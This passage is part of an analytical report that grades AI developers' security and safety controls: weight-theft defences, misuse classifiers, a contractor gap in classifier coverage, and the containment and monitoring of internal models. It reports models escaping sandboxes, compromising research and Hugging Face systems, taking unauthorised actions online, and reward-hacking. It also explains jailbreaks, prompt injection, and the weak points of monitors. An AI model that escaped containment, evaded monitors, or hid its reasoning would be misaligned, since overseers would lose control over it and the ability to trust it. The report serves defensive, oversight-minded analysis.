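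The 93-day estimate holds only if the thief can't shrink the file and has only one route out. Developers often store each weight in fewer bits to save memory, which somewhat reduces the model's quality, and a thief could do the same. Going from 16 bits to 4 would cut the 93 days to 23. With ten routes, each with its own limit of one megabit per second, the thief could send the full-size file in about nine days.

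Anyone who controls the network limiter can raise the limit, so the limiter must meet Anderson's old requirement that a mechanism be tamper-proof. RAND therefore calls for the limit to be in hardware by SL4. A network limit doesn't apply to a drive that someone carries out of the building, so the SL5 draft, which moves large transfers onto drives, also needs guarded buildings.

The bandwidth limit has to be high enough for legitimate traffic. If a cluster sends customers a million tokens (fragments of words) per second, at about four bytes each, it needs 32 megabits per second. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy out a terabyte in under three days. The company can reduce this risk by allowing only text in the expected format through that route, but a thief could still hide data in the text. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this control. Some considered it extremely useful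 and compatible with normal work, while others thought it was ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use.

The limit also protects only large files. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up report on the ideas behind models, points out that some of these ideas can leak in a brief conversation. The limit doesn't prevent distillation either, in which someone trains a new model to imitate the original's answers without access to its weights.

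In May 2025, Anthropic called its own limits on how fast data can leave its systems "preliminary". It expected them to become low enough "over time" that stealing weights undetected would be very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet low enough. It didn't publish the speed. It found that setting the limits forced it to learn where its data was going.

### Approved software only

Attackers often get into a company through malware on an employee's laptop. With allowlisting, the laptop runs only programs on an approved list. This blocks even new malware, which ordinary antivirus software can miss because it has to recognise a program as bad.

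Allowlisting doesn't stop an attacker from misusing approved programs, a technique called "living off the land". It is also hard to apply to engineers' laptops, because engineers need to write and run new code. Anthropic claims only that its version, together with other device security software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". The control counts as enforced with a bypass and as reported, because the company doesn't describe who can add a program to the list.

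The same idea gives stronger protection on machines that do only one thing. The SL5 draft applies it to the weight enclaves, where there should be very little software to approve. The drawback is that researchers can't run quick experiments in the enclaves.

### Isolated hardware

The remaining mechanism is to keep the weights where most of the company's computers can't reach them. A company can divide its network into segments, as Anthropic reports doing, so that someone who breaks into one doesn't automatically get into the next. A company can also disconnect the network from the internet, or keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor that uses them.

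That last approach is called confidential computing. The weights arrive at the chip encrypted. The chip decrypts them internally and encrypts anything confidential before sending it to the rest of the machine. Even someone with full control of the server should see only scrambled data. RAND's experts strongly agreed that this was the right next step, although it wasn't ready for production in 2024.

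In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in hardware protections. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on the server's main processor, and commercial designs generally don't try to resist someone with physical access to the hardware. An attacker may also be able to extract data by combining individually permitted operations. Developers can't fix all of these gaps themselves, and chip makers need years to add security features.

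In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it might "eventually" have to move weights to disconnected networks, and that its limits on outbound traffic were a step in that direction. The move to disconnected networks counts as an intention. Network segmentation counts as enforced with a bypass, because an administrator can usually open a path between segments and Anthropic doesn't say that its administrators can't.

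### What Anthropic promised

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was in force when the company activated ASL-3. It required weights to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft and listed areas the company had to address, such as access controls, monitoring and audits. For each area, the policy described what Anthropic "expected" the work to include. These descriptions mentioned access management and software authorisation, but not approval by two people or limits on outbound data. Anthropic could have dropped those last two controls without breaking its policy, as long as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still judged the weights highly protected.

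A few promises were more definite. The company expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security and related work, and reported 5.2%. If it couldn't meet the standard for a model that needed it, it had to find equally good temporary measures or, failing that, delete the weights. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable. These commitments were strong but procedural, because people had to carry them out.

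The ASL-3 report states that outside audits of an early design led to improvements, but it doesn't include the auditors' findings. The individual controls therefore count as "reported".

### The insiders left out

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3, and removed "sophisticated" insiders from the standard's scope. Anthropic defined these insiders by their access, as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. The standard still covered a salesperson who tried to steal the weights, but not an engineer whose job involved working with them.

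Anthropic's policy explains that it leaves out state programmes that specifically target the company because Anthropic expected testing to confirm that a model at this level wouldn't add much to what such states could already do. That reasoning doesn't apply to an angry engineer, who could give the weights to anyone. The footnote on insiders gives no separate explanation, only a commitment to improve protection as the company prepares for higher levels. In February 2026, Anthropic said more directly that defending against sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers would take more investment in security than it had "currently achieved".

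One objection is that a company shouldn't narrow a standard a week before it has to meet it. If the company sets the standard by what it can manage, the standard no longer reflects how much security the model's dangers require. Omitting disgruntled employees looks worse against RAND's scale, which places them at SL3, alongside the criminal groups that ASL-3 does cover. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

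Anthropic's exclusion has some merit, because people who work with weights every day are very hard to defend against, and an honest exclusion is better than a promise the company can't keep. RAND's experts disagreed about whether to address this risk by reducing the number of people with access to the low tens, which some thought unnecessary or impractical. Anthropic also kept its two-person rule, which constrains the same employees it had excluded. But the exclusion would have been more convincing if the company had made it, with reasons, well before the standard was about to apply.

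### Version 3 and the hardening of 2026

Since February 2026, version 3 of the policy has covered all of Anthropic's models, including those released under earlier versions. The company dropped its lists of required controls and kept "ASL-3" mainly as a description. The safeguards still "aim" to leave weights highly protected against most attackers, and the same insiders and state attackers remain out of scope. Nobody could identify an action that would break this commitment, so it only states an intention.

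Plans for better security are now in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic describes as containing its goals and specific plans for safeguards. Future risk reports are supposed to cover progress, so readers should learn what the company says about its own delays. A goal in a roadmap is still weaker than a condition the company must meet to keep a model. The February risk report lists ten weight-security controls, including all those described above that Anthropic says it runs, but it reports them as current practice rather than as commitments.

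According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team began directing a company-wide effort in early April that took priority over research where necessary. The company judged its Mythos model capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers, and its own use of AI agents had outgrown its access controls. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers joined them, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

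Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, which is probably the most important result for weight security. People have to open each route they need, so a forgotten route stays closed, whereas a speed limit works only on the routes somebody remembered to limit. The control counts as enforced with a bypass, because Anthropic doesn't say who can open a route or whether they need anyone's agreement.

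Anthropic also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. It gave no before-and-after figures and didn't publish the exit criteria. Reassigning 150 engineers is good evidence that the company took the problem seriously, but it isn't a control, and most of the engineers have returned to their previous work. Anthropic presents all of this as work it has done, and doesn't promise to keep the default block or to cap the number of accounts.

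### OpenAI's list

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is more specific about mechanisms than Google's and includes several that also appear in Anthropic's reports. Besides the encryption, logging and approval by several people already mentioned, OpenAI limits the rate at which staff can access the parameters of unreleased models through its internal interfaces. It also runs models in sandboxes that restrict outbound connections by default, screens staff, and watches for unusual activity.

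The default restriction on outbound connections is graded as enforced with a bypass, because OpenAI doesn't explain who can lift it. The rate limit is best graded as detected, for the same reason as Anthropic's, and OpenAI gives no figure for it either. The framework doesn't specify whether approval by several people is enforced by software or only required by a written rule, so it gets the lower grade of procedural. OpenAI also writes that it "may" monitor and log how staff are given access, which is only an intention.

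OpenAI reports these controls in an official framework, which gives them more weight than a blog post would, but it does not clearly promise to keep each one. It describes the document as a record of its "current" processes and introduces the controls as a "non-exhaustive list" of ways to meet its security goals. The general duty is to have "appropriate" security.

IFP objected in its essay that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. The list partly addresses this by naming measures, but they don't get stricter as models become more dangerous. The framework therefore doesn't specify which additional protections a more capable model would get.

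### Google's unnamed controls

Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, calls for stronger security as capability rises but mostly leaves out the mechanisms. Measures to prevent "unilateral access" and data theft, which would presumably include two-person approval and outbound limits, appear only in a footnote about level 3, and isolation of the weights appears in a footnote about level 4. Both footnotes use the words "may include", so the framework doesn't bind the company to any of the five mechanisms, even at the thresholds where it recommends them.

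Google may well run all five. RAND names it among the victims of Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign that stole trade secrets from leading US companies, so it has long had reason to take such attacks seriously. The framework refers to Google's common security infrastructure and to regular penetration tests, in which people try to break in, and adds that security "may commonly exceed" the recommended levels. This evidence is about the company's security in general, and doesn't show how many people can reach the weights of its latest Gemini model or how fast someone could copy them out.

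Someone at Google also has to decide when security below the recommended level is adequate. The GovAI member's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the move to 2+ but criticizes the governance section for not saying who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

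## Blocking dangerous uses of released models

People who want to misuse a model can open an account and ask it for help, so few will try to steal its weights. Their requests run on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, which gives the developer several ways to limit misuse. It can train the model to refuse, screen requests and answers with a classifier, review traffic afterwards, and ban accounts. It can also reserve some access for users it has vetted.

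The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes developers using such measures in complementary layers, without relying on any single one. Layers help most when they fail independently, but in 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one setting had disabled two of its layers at once.

### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it examples of requests it should decline, or by rewarding it for declining them. The model then refuses wherever it runs, with no extra software. But users can sometimes get around this training with a jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request so that the model answers when it should refuse. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an open question whether developers can make refusal training reliable. This training counts as "enforced with a bypass" because one person with the right wording can defeat it.

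A blocking classifier is a separate model, so a user who fools the main model must still get past the classifier. In its May 2025 report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explained how it built its classifiers. Staff sorted possible uses into three groups: prohibited, clearly fine, and possibly legitimate but with some bearing on weapons. They generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers work in real time, and at first they covered only biological weapons.

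Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop "universal" jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards reliably. Its outside experts thought that building a chemical weapon takes long, error-prone work, so a model would contribute mostly through repeated help. The classifiers often catch individual dangerous facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin, but Anthropic didn't design them to catch every one.

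Suppose a classifier misses 5% of dangerous answers, and someone needs 20 of them. If the misses are random, that person will need about 400 attempts, and the classifier will block about 380 of them, leaving a conspicuous record for anyone who looks. With a universal jailbreak, the person may get each of the 20 answers on the first attempt. Classifiers also block some harmless exchanges by mistake. If a classifier does this once in every thousand harmless exchanges, it will interrupt 1,000 in every million.

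A classifier runs automatically, but its judgments are probabilistic. It counts as enforced with a bypass because jailbreaks can get past it and the developer can exempt traffic from it.

Outsiders have made serious attempts to break Anthropic's classifiers. The company pays people who report universal jailbreaks, and by May 2025 this and other testing had found a small number that might have worked. Anthropic said it had found effective fixes. The blogger thezvi (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, based on the company's August 2026 report, that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods are. The classifiers' resistance to attack therefore counts as "checked", but their coverage is only "reported", because people who attack a protected product don't learn which other routes to the model lack protection.

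### Reviewing traffic and banning accounts

Software that reviews conversations afterwards doesn't keep users waiting, so it can be slower and more accurate than a blocking classifier. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers this way to find jailbreaks that got through, and aims to strengthen the blocking classifiers within days or weeks. One method is to train a classifier on many variations of a successful attack, written by a language model. In Anthropic's research, this substantially reduced the success of similar attacks but helped less against different ones.

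Later review counts as detection, because by then the user already has the answer. It also works only on conversations the company has kept. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, including for customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing. The company argues that a weapons project or hacking campaign can consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. It had caught several attacks made through customers' stolen accounts or keys, and only by comparing many requests. Anthropic hasn't said what share of its traffic it can review.

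Review can lead to a ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals in the second half of 2025. The bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so the total doesn't show how many involved weapons.

*Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, CNN) describes five cases that are more relevant. They included possible gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities. Anthropic blocked the accounts, but these users had already got around its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Someone that determined can probably open another account. Software enforces a ban once it is in place, but someone must first notice the misuse and respond, so this layer also counts as detected.

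### Exemptions for trusted users

A vaccine researcher may need answers that a classifier would block. Anthropic can exempt such users from particular classifiers after checking that their organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. It describes this vetting as manual. It continues to monitor exempted users and can switch the classifiers back on. This report grades the exemption process as procedural because, although software applies the exemption, a person grants it and no mechanism stops that person from making a mistake.

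Exemptions can cover much more than a few questions. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, as ai.rud.is points out, but Fable 5 has broader classifier coverage and is generally available, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software.

An outsider might also hijack an exempted user's AI agent through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. It argues that criminals already have a strong financial reason to hijack agents for free computing, which would be easier, yet no large operation of that kind seems to have succeeded. This is some evidence against large-scale hijacking, but weaker evidence against a single attack on one exempted laboratory, which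 might never become public.

| Layer | What it does | Grade | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines | Enforced with a bypass | Jailbreaks |
| Blocking classifier | Software stops the request or answer | Enforced with a bypass | Jailbreaks, exemptions, traffic it doesn't cover |
| Later review | Software flags the conversation | Detected | No transcript, or a slow response |
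| Account ban | Software shuts out a user whom the company has caught | Detected | Missed misuse, new accounts |
| Vetted access | Staff decide whom to exempt | Procedural | Poor vetting, hijacked accounts |

### What the frameworks require

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", but not this particular set of layers, so people had to judge what was robust enough. Anthropic matched its safeguards to seven criteria, including red-teaming, monitoring and rapid remediation, and a company could conceivably meet all seven without a blocking classifier. The current policy names classifier guards in its plan for the biological and chemical threshold. Anthropic's practice has been more specific than its original promise, but the company reserved the right to turn the safeguards off if it decided a model didn't need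 them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also commits the company to less than it reports doing. The framework lists automatic blocking only as an example of a safeguard. But in July 2025, when OpenAI first treated a product as having High capability in biology, it described a fast classifier that picked out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model that decided whether to block the answer. This report classifies that filter as "enforced with a bypass" and "reported".

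The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework listed safety training, misuse filtering and detection, and response protocols, to be used "as appropriate". That wording doesn't commit Google to a classifier. The framework allowed general release only after a governance body had approved the case that the safeguards were adequate, which is a procedural control. Google belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose report covers all five layers in some form. But the report describes in general terms measures that members are "employing or researching", so it isn't evidence that any one member runs a particular layer.

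### Eleven months without classifiers

AI developers pay people to talk to their models and rate the answers, then train on the results. Anthropic does this work on human-feedback platforms, and outside vendors supply and vet many of the workers. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic through these platforms from May 2025, when it first deployed models with those safeguards, until April 2026.

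According to the report's figures, cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a setting attached to the traffic that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewers therefore received no alerts from these platforms, and finding the missed cases later required going back to the raw transcripts.

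That left the vendors' hiring checks as an important safeguard. Anthropic admitted that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It thought such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026, for example as a red-teamer.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people typed during the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

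| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the last group and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

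The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of this reassurance. A red-teaming job would have given an attacker good cover, and staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts. Even if all 30 were harmless, a sample that small can't rule out with 95% confidence that about 9% of the 378 were harmful. There is no evidence that any were harmful, but Anthropic could have read the other 348 fairly cheaply, given what it had said about hiring.

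Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it thinks a weapon-maker would need sustained help. However, 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of 2,660 each, so some workers had time for a long project spread over many short conversations. thezvi also questions whether sustained help is necessary, because an attacker stuck on a single step might need only one good answer. Anthropic's conclusion is still plausible, since its search covered the whole period and found very little. But the search relied on a model that can miss things, and the company did the checking itself.

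Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, published while the gap was still open, did not include the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. It rated the risk of the company's models helping people make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low". The discovery led Anthropic to correct that rating to "low" in August.

### The contractors' API key

Anthropic disclosed a separate incident involving the same platforms. In April 2026, an outsider told the company that contractors at data-labelling vendors were using models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web, a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without classifiers that block biological content.

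Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It said nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data. thezvi thinks it unlikely that the contractors were working on biological weapons and worries more that they used the model's answers to train a copy.

The response was fast, but it began only after someone outside the company raised the problem. The classifiers couldn't have helped, because they weren't running on that route. Vetting didn't help either, because the contractors already had permission to use the platform.

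### Counting the routes

Neither incident required a jailbreak. thezvi writes that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had used a route the classifiers didn't screen. Developers work hard to measure how often a classifier catches dangerous requests, but that rate applies only to the traffic it screens. If a classifier catches 99% of the dangerous requests it screens and covers 98% of traffic, it will catch about 97% of dangerous requests that arrive by random routes, but none from someone who deliberately uses the unscreened 2%.

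The 98% figure is hypothetical, because Anthropic hasn't published a coverage figure for its classifiers. Before August 2026, a careful reader would have graded the classifiers as enforced with a bypass and "reported", with coverage "unknown". That grade would have been correct for ordinary customers but wrong for 50,000 other people. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic listed "Real-time classifier guards consistent across environments" as its safeguard for models running on partners' systems. Anthropic may not have considered feedback platforms when it wrote this, and such an oversight can leave a whole access route off a list.

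The flag made the problem much harder to notice because it switched off logging as well as blocking. If logging had stayed on, the logs would have filled with alerts, and someone would probably have investigated. A company can prevent this by ensuring that no setting can disable both a control and the record of what it catches, and by requiring a second person to approve any exemption. An auditor might also have found the gap by comparing the list of people who could reach a model with the traffic its classifiers had screened.

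Anthropic concluded that there is now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It said it was disclosing the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. The Next Web observed in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, but this lack of disclosure isn't evidence that rivals' coverage is better.

### When anyone can download the model

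Most of these layers depend on the developer running the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer no longer has traffic to screen, conversations to review or accounts to ban. Vetted access is pointless because anyone can download the whole model. The developer can publish a classifier with the weights, but each user decides whether to run it. Rapid response to new jailbreaks also stops working, because the developer can't force a fix onto copies that people have already downloaded.

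A licence can still forbid certain uses. This is a procedural control, and a weak one, because the developer will rarely find out that someone has broken the licence.

Refusal training stays in the published weights, but users can remove it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data. According to the Frontier Model Forum, users can also get around this by fine-tuning the model on the missing material or including it in their request. A model may also work out dangerous methods from harmless facts, and a filter that removed everything relevant would make the model much worse at medicine and science. Unlearning, which removes knowledge after training, may be reversible with a small dataset.

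Filtering can still help against people who don't have the filtered-out material or wouldn't know what to look for. It counts as enforced with a bypass, since one knowledgeable user can undo it and the developer can't stop them.

Many people will use an open model through a hosting company instead of running it themselves. The host can screen requests and ban accounts, much as Anthropic does. But the original developer can't make every host do this, and a banned user can switch to another host.

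Open models can also make controls on closed models less effective. ai.rud.is complains that Mythos 5 is still invitation-only while models its author considers equally capable, such as GLM 5.3, "roam free". This is one person's opinion, not a test result. If it is right, people refused access to Mythos 5 will mostly use a comparable model instead.

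## Containing and monitoring models inside the company

Before a company releases a model, staff train it, test it and use it to write code, often with the public product's safeguards not yet in place or some of them deliberately turned off. During this period, safety depends much more on what the model can access and who is monitoring it.

### Why internal use is risky

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company first deployed Claude Mythos Preview internally, for research, model training, security and work on safeguards, and then gave it to a few customers. The model often worked as an autonomous agent. It could use the company's computing resources but had no permission to manage access controls. Anthropic conceded that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the report considers, so limits on its access were not enough to rule out any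 of those actions.

Those actions include undermining safety research, hiding backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of later models and copying itself out of the company. Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises OpenAI's November account of its safeguards, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. In the research stage, the model stays in isolated environments. In internal deployment, staff use it for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this step a major change in risk.

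OpenAI gives three reasons for strict controls on research. The models haven't finished their safety training or review. Researchers sometimes run them on an unusually large scale, as when 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that nobody looks at individually.

Tests of hacking ability add another risk because testers often get a version of the model with reduced safeguards. A model that refused to hack would appear less capable than it is. Anthropic points out that models do better on these tests if they persist and find ways around obstacles, and that testers run the tests many thousands of times. If a model tried to escape in one run in 5,000, the chance of at least one attempt in 10,000 runs would be about 86%.

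Internal use also reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways when staff began using it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

### Blocking and watching

If a sandbox's network is closed by default, a model inside can't reach the internet unless someone has opened a route or the model finds a flaw. Other controls block particular actions. Anthropic runs an automated review of changes to its infrastructure code before they merge into the main version, and it uses sandboxes or classifiers on its most autonomous internal agents. OpenAI generally requires staff who use Codex, its coding tool, to turn on Auto-Review, which assesses risky-looking actions and refers them back to the user.

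These controls count as enforced with a bypass, because neither company has made clear who can override them. The reviewers and classifiers can also misjudge what the model is trying to do, whereas a closed network doesn't depend on that judgment.

Monitoring after the fact is weaker than prevention. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported that as of March, another model reviewed each coding agent's session after it ended and sent suspicious cases to people. If an agent had deleted something important at the start of a session, the review could only have helped with the clean-up, so this report classifies the safeguard as "detected".

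Monitors are also more useful if the model's written reasoning accurately reflects what it is doing. Anthropic tries hard to avoid training on this reasoning because doing so could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It found that misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to do this anyway, and it has since added technical measures to reduce the risk.

Claims about how well a company has tested its monitors also need close reading. Three days after publishing the April risk update, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that red-teamers had attacked one key component of its training monitor, not the full system.

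### The incidents of July and August 2026

In July, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model most involved was a research model OpenAI didn't plan to release. OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports. This outside scrutiny of the incident doesn't tell us how well the controls OpenAI added later work.

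Two months earlier, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework had listed sandboxes that restrict outbound connections by default among the company's current controls. That description may have been accurate, but a capable model can still find a way around such restrictions. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone can't contain its most capable models.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Someone had mistakenly left a third-party test environment open to the internet, so the models hadn't needed to break out. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* links these incidents, and similar ones that Meta reported, to testing by the security firm Irregular.

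On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access because the test needed it, so better isolation would not have helped. They would have needed a way to limit what the model did online.

Anthropic partly blames the models' behaviour. They had been told that the environment was simulated, and may have interpreted evidence of a real internet connection as consistent with this. They would also take harmful actions to solve a narrow task. The company suspected that flawed training had contributed, so it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's publicly available models misbehaved less.

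In a related test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Better training can evidently make escape attempts rarer. But a model may behave differently outside the test, and OpenAI itself believes it can't yet rely on training alone to prevent harm during research.

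### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, in the large security effort it began in April.

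The main addition is a classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape, or unexpectedly getting internet access. If the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike the monitors Schneider described, it has to recognise dangerous steps from examples, so it may miss unfamiliar ones. For that reason, and because Anthropic doesn't say who can turn it off, it counts as enforced with a bypass.

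Anthropic had to modify the classifier for reinforcement learning. If a model lost its reward every time the classifier stopped it, training could teach it to evade the classifier instead of staying inside the boundary. The company says the modified version is designed not to encourage this, but it doesn't explain how.

Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and had pre-release models look for weaknesses in that isolation. It searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling. It did find that models had exploited several misconfigurations, though none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. The search relied on automated monitors, so it could have missed something.

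Coverage is still incomplete. Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use but gave no percentage. It was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which suggests they could still do so in August. A similar oversight had left its contractors' conversations without biological-weapons classifiers for eleven months.

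People can also dismiss accurate warnings. In some cases, Anthropic's reviewers dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

### Rules for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its pre-release models after the incidents. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and resumed the tests once these were in place. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally.

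By default, the test should run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. Testers should keep the access keys outside the sandbox and verify the whole configuration before every evaluation. This verification most directly addresses the mistake behind the July incidents. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

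Before the real test, testers should have the model examine the sandbox for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. They should instruct it to stop and report if it gets out. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent given a broken task often looks for another way to complete it.

The practices also cover prompt wording. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", which may be false. In the July incidents, the false statement may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real. Like a rule for employees, though, an instruction to a model works only if the model follows it.

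A monitor that is given the limits of the test should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model exceeds those limits, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

Some of these measures would block a model, but the practices as a whole are procedural because Anthropic relies on testers to carry them out. Anthropic could make the central rule more enforceable by having software confirm that the sandbox is closed before a tester can run the model, but it hasn't said that it does this. The practices don't yet cover partners who use Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards. Anthropic was still writing a companion set for those partners in August.

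### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately. By 18 August, it had "defined and started implementing" stronger isolation, which was meant to ensure that breaking into one job or supporting service would no longer be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

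The November account describes three layers of isolation. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these layers. These tests are better evidence than a design diagram, but OpenAI is testing its own work. The isolation counts as "enforced with a bypass" because OpenAI doesn't say who can open a route through it.

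OpenAI also expanded monitoring beyond training and evaluations. From 7 August, it required monitoring for every use of Astra with tools, and by November the company reported that it was monitoring all internal use of frontier models with tools.

The first detectors in this system have to use little compute because they inspect the model's internal activity at every token. The more powerful investigators have to check the detectors' alarms, because a detector that wrongly fired once in ten million tokens would produce 100,000 false alarms in a trillion tokens.

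OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored use, though the figure varies considerably between kinds of work. The estimate is a sign of how seriously OpenAI takes the problem, but it also shows how much computing power a company could free up by quietly reducing coverage.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. For the most serious alerts, the teams it pages have another 30 minutes to clear the alarm, so an incident could continue for about an hour even if everyone met their targets.

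If they can't, they "are expected to pause the activity". SecurityWeek reported this slightly more strongly, as a requirement. The alert counts as detected, but the pause counts as procedural because OpenAI's August description mentions nothing that would stop the activity if the teams were slow or kept arguing.

False alarms that stopped large training runs would be expensive, which gives OpenAI a reason to leave this decision to people instead of having software stop the run after 30 minutes.

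An incident on 20 September showed the weakness of relying on people. An OpenAI agent doing a training task reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported that the agent still ran for 2.5 hours, which means more than two hours passed between the start of the human check and the stop.

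OpenAI presumably wrote the 30-minute rule for breaches like this one, in which an agent reached the internet from a closed environment. If so, people missed the target by a wide margin a month after the company announced it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks in two independent layers.

### A stop within 35 seconds

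On 9 November, OpenAI announced a central system that tracks research jobs and can stop them. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

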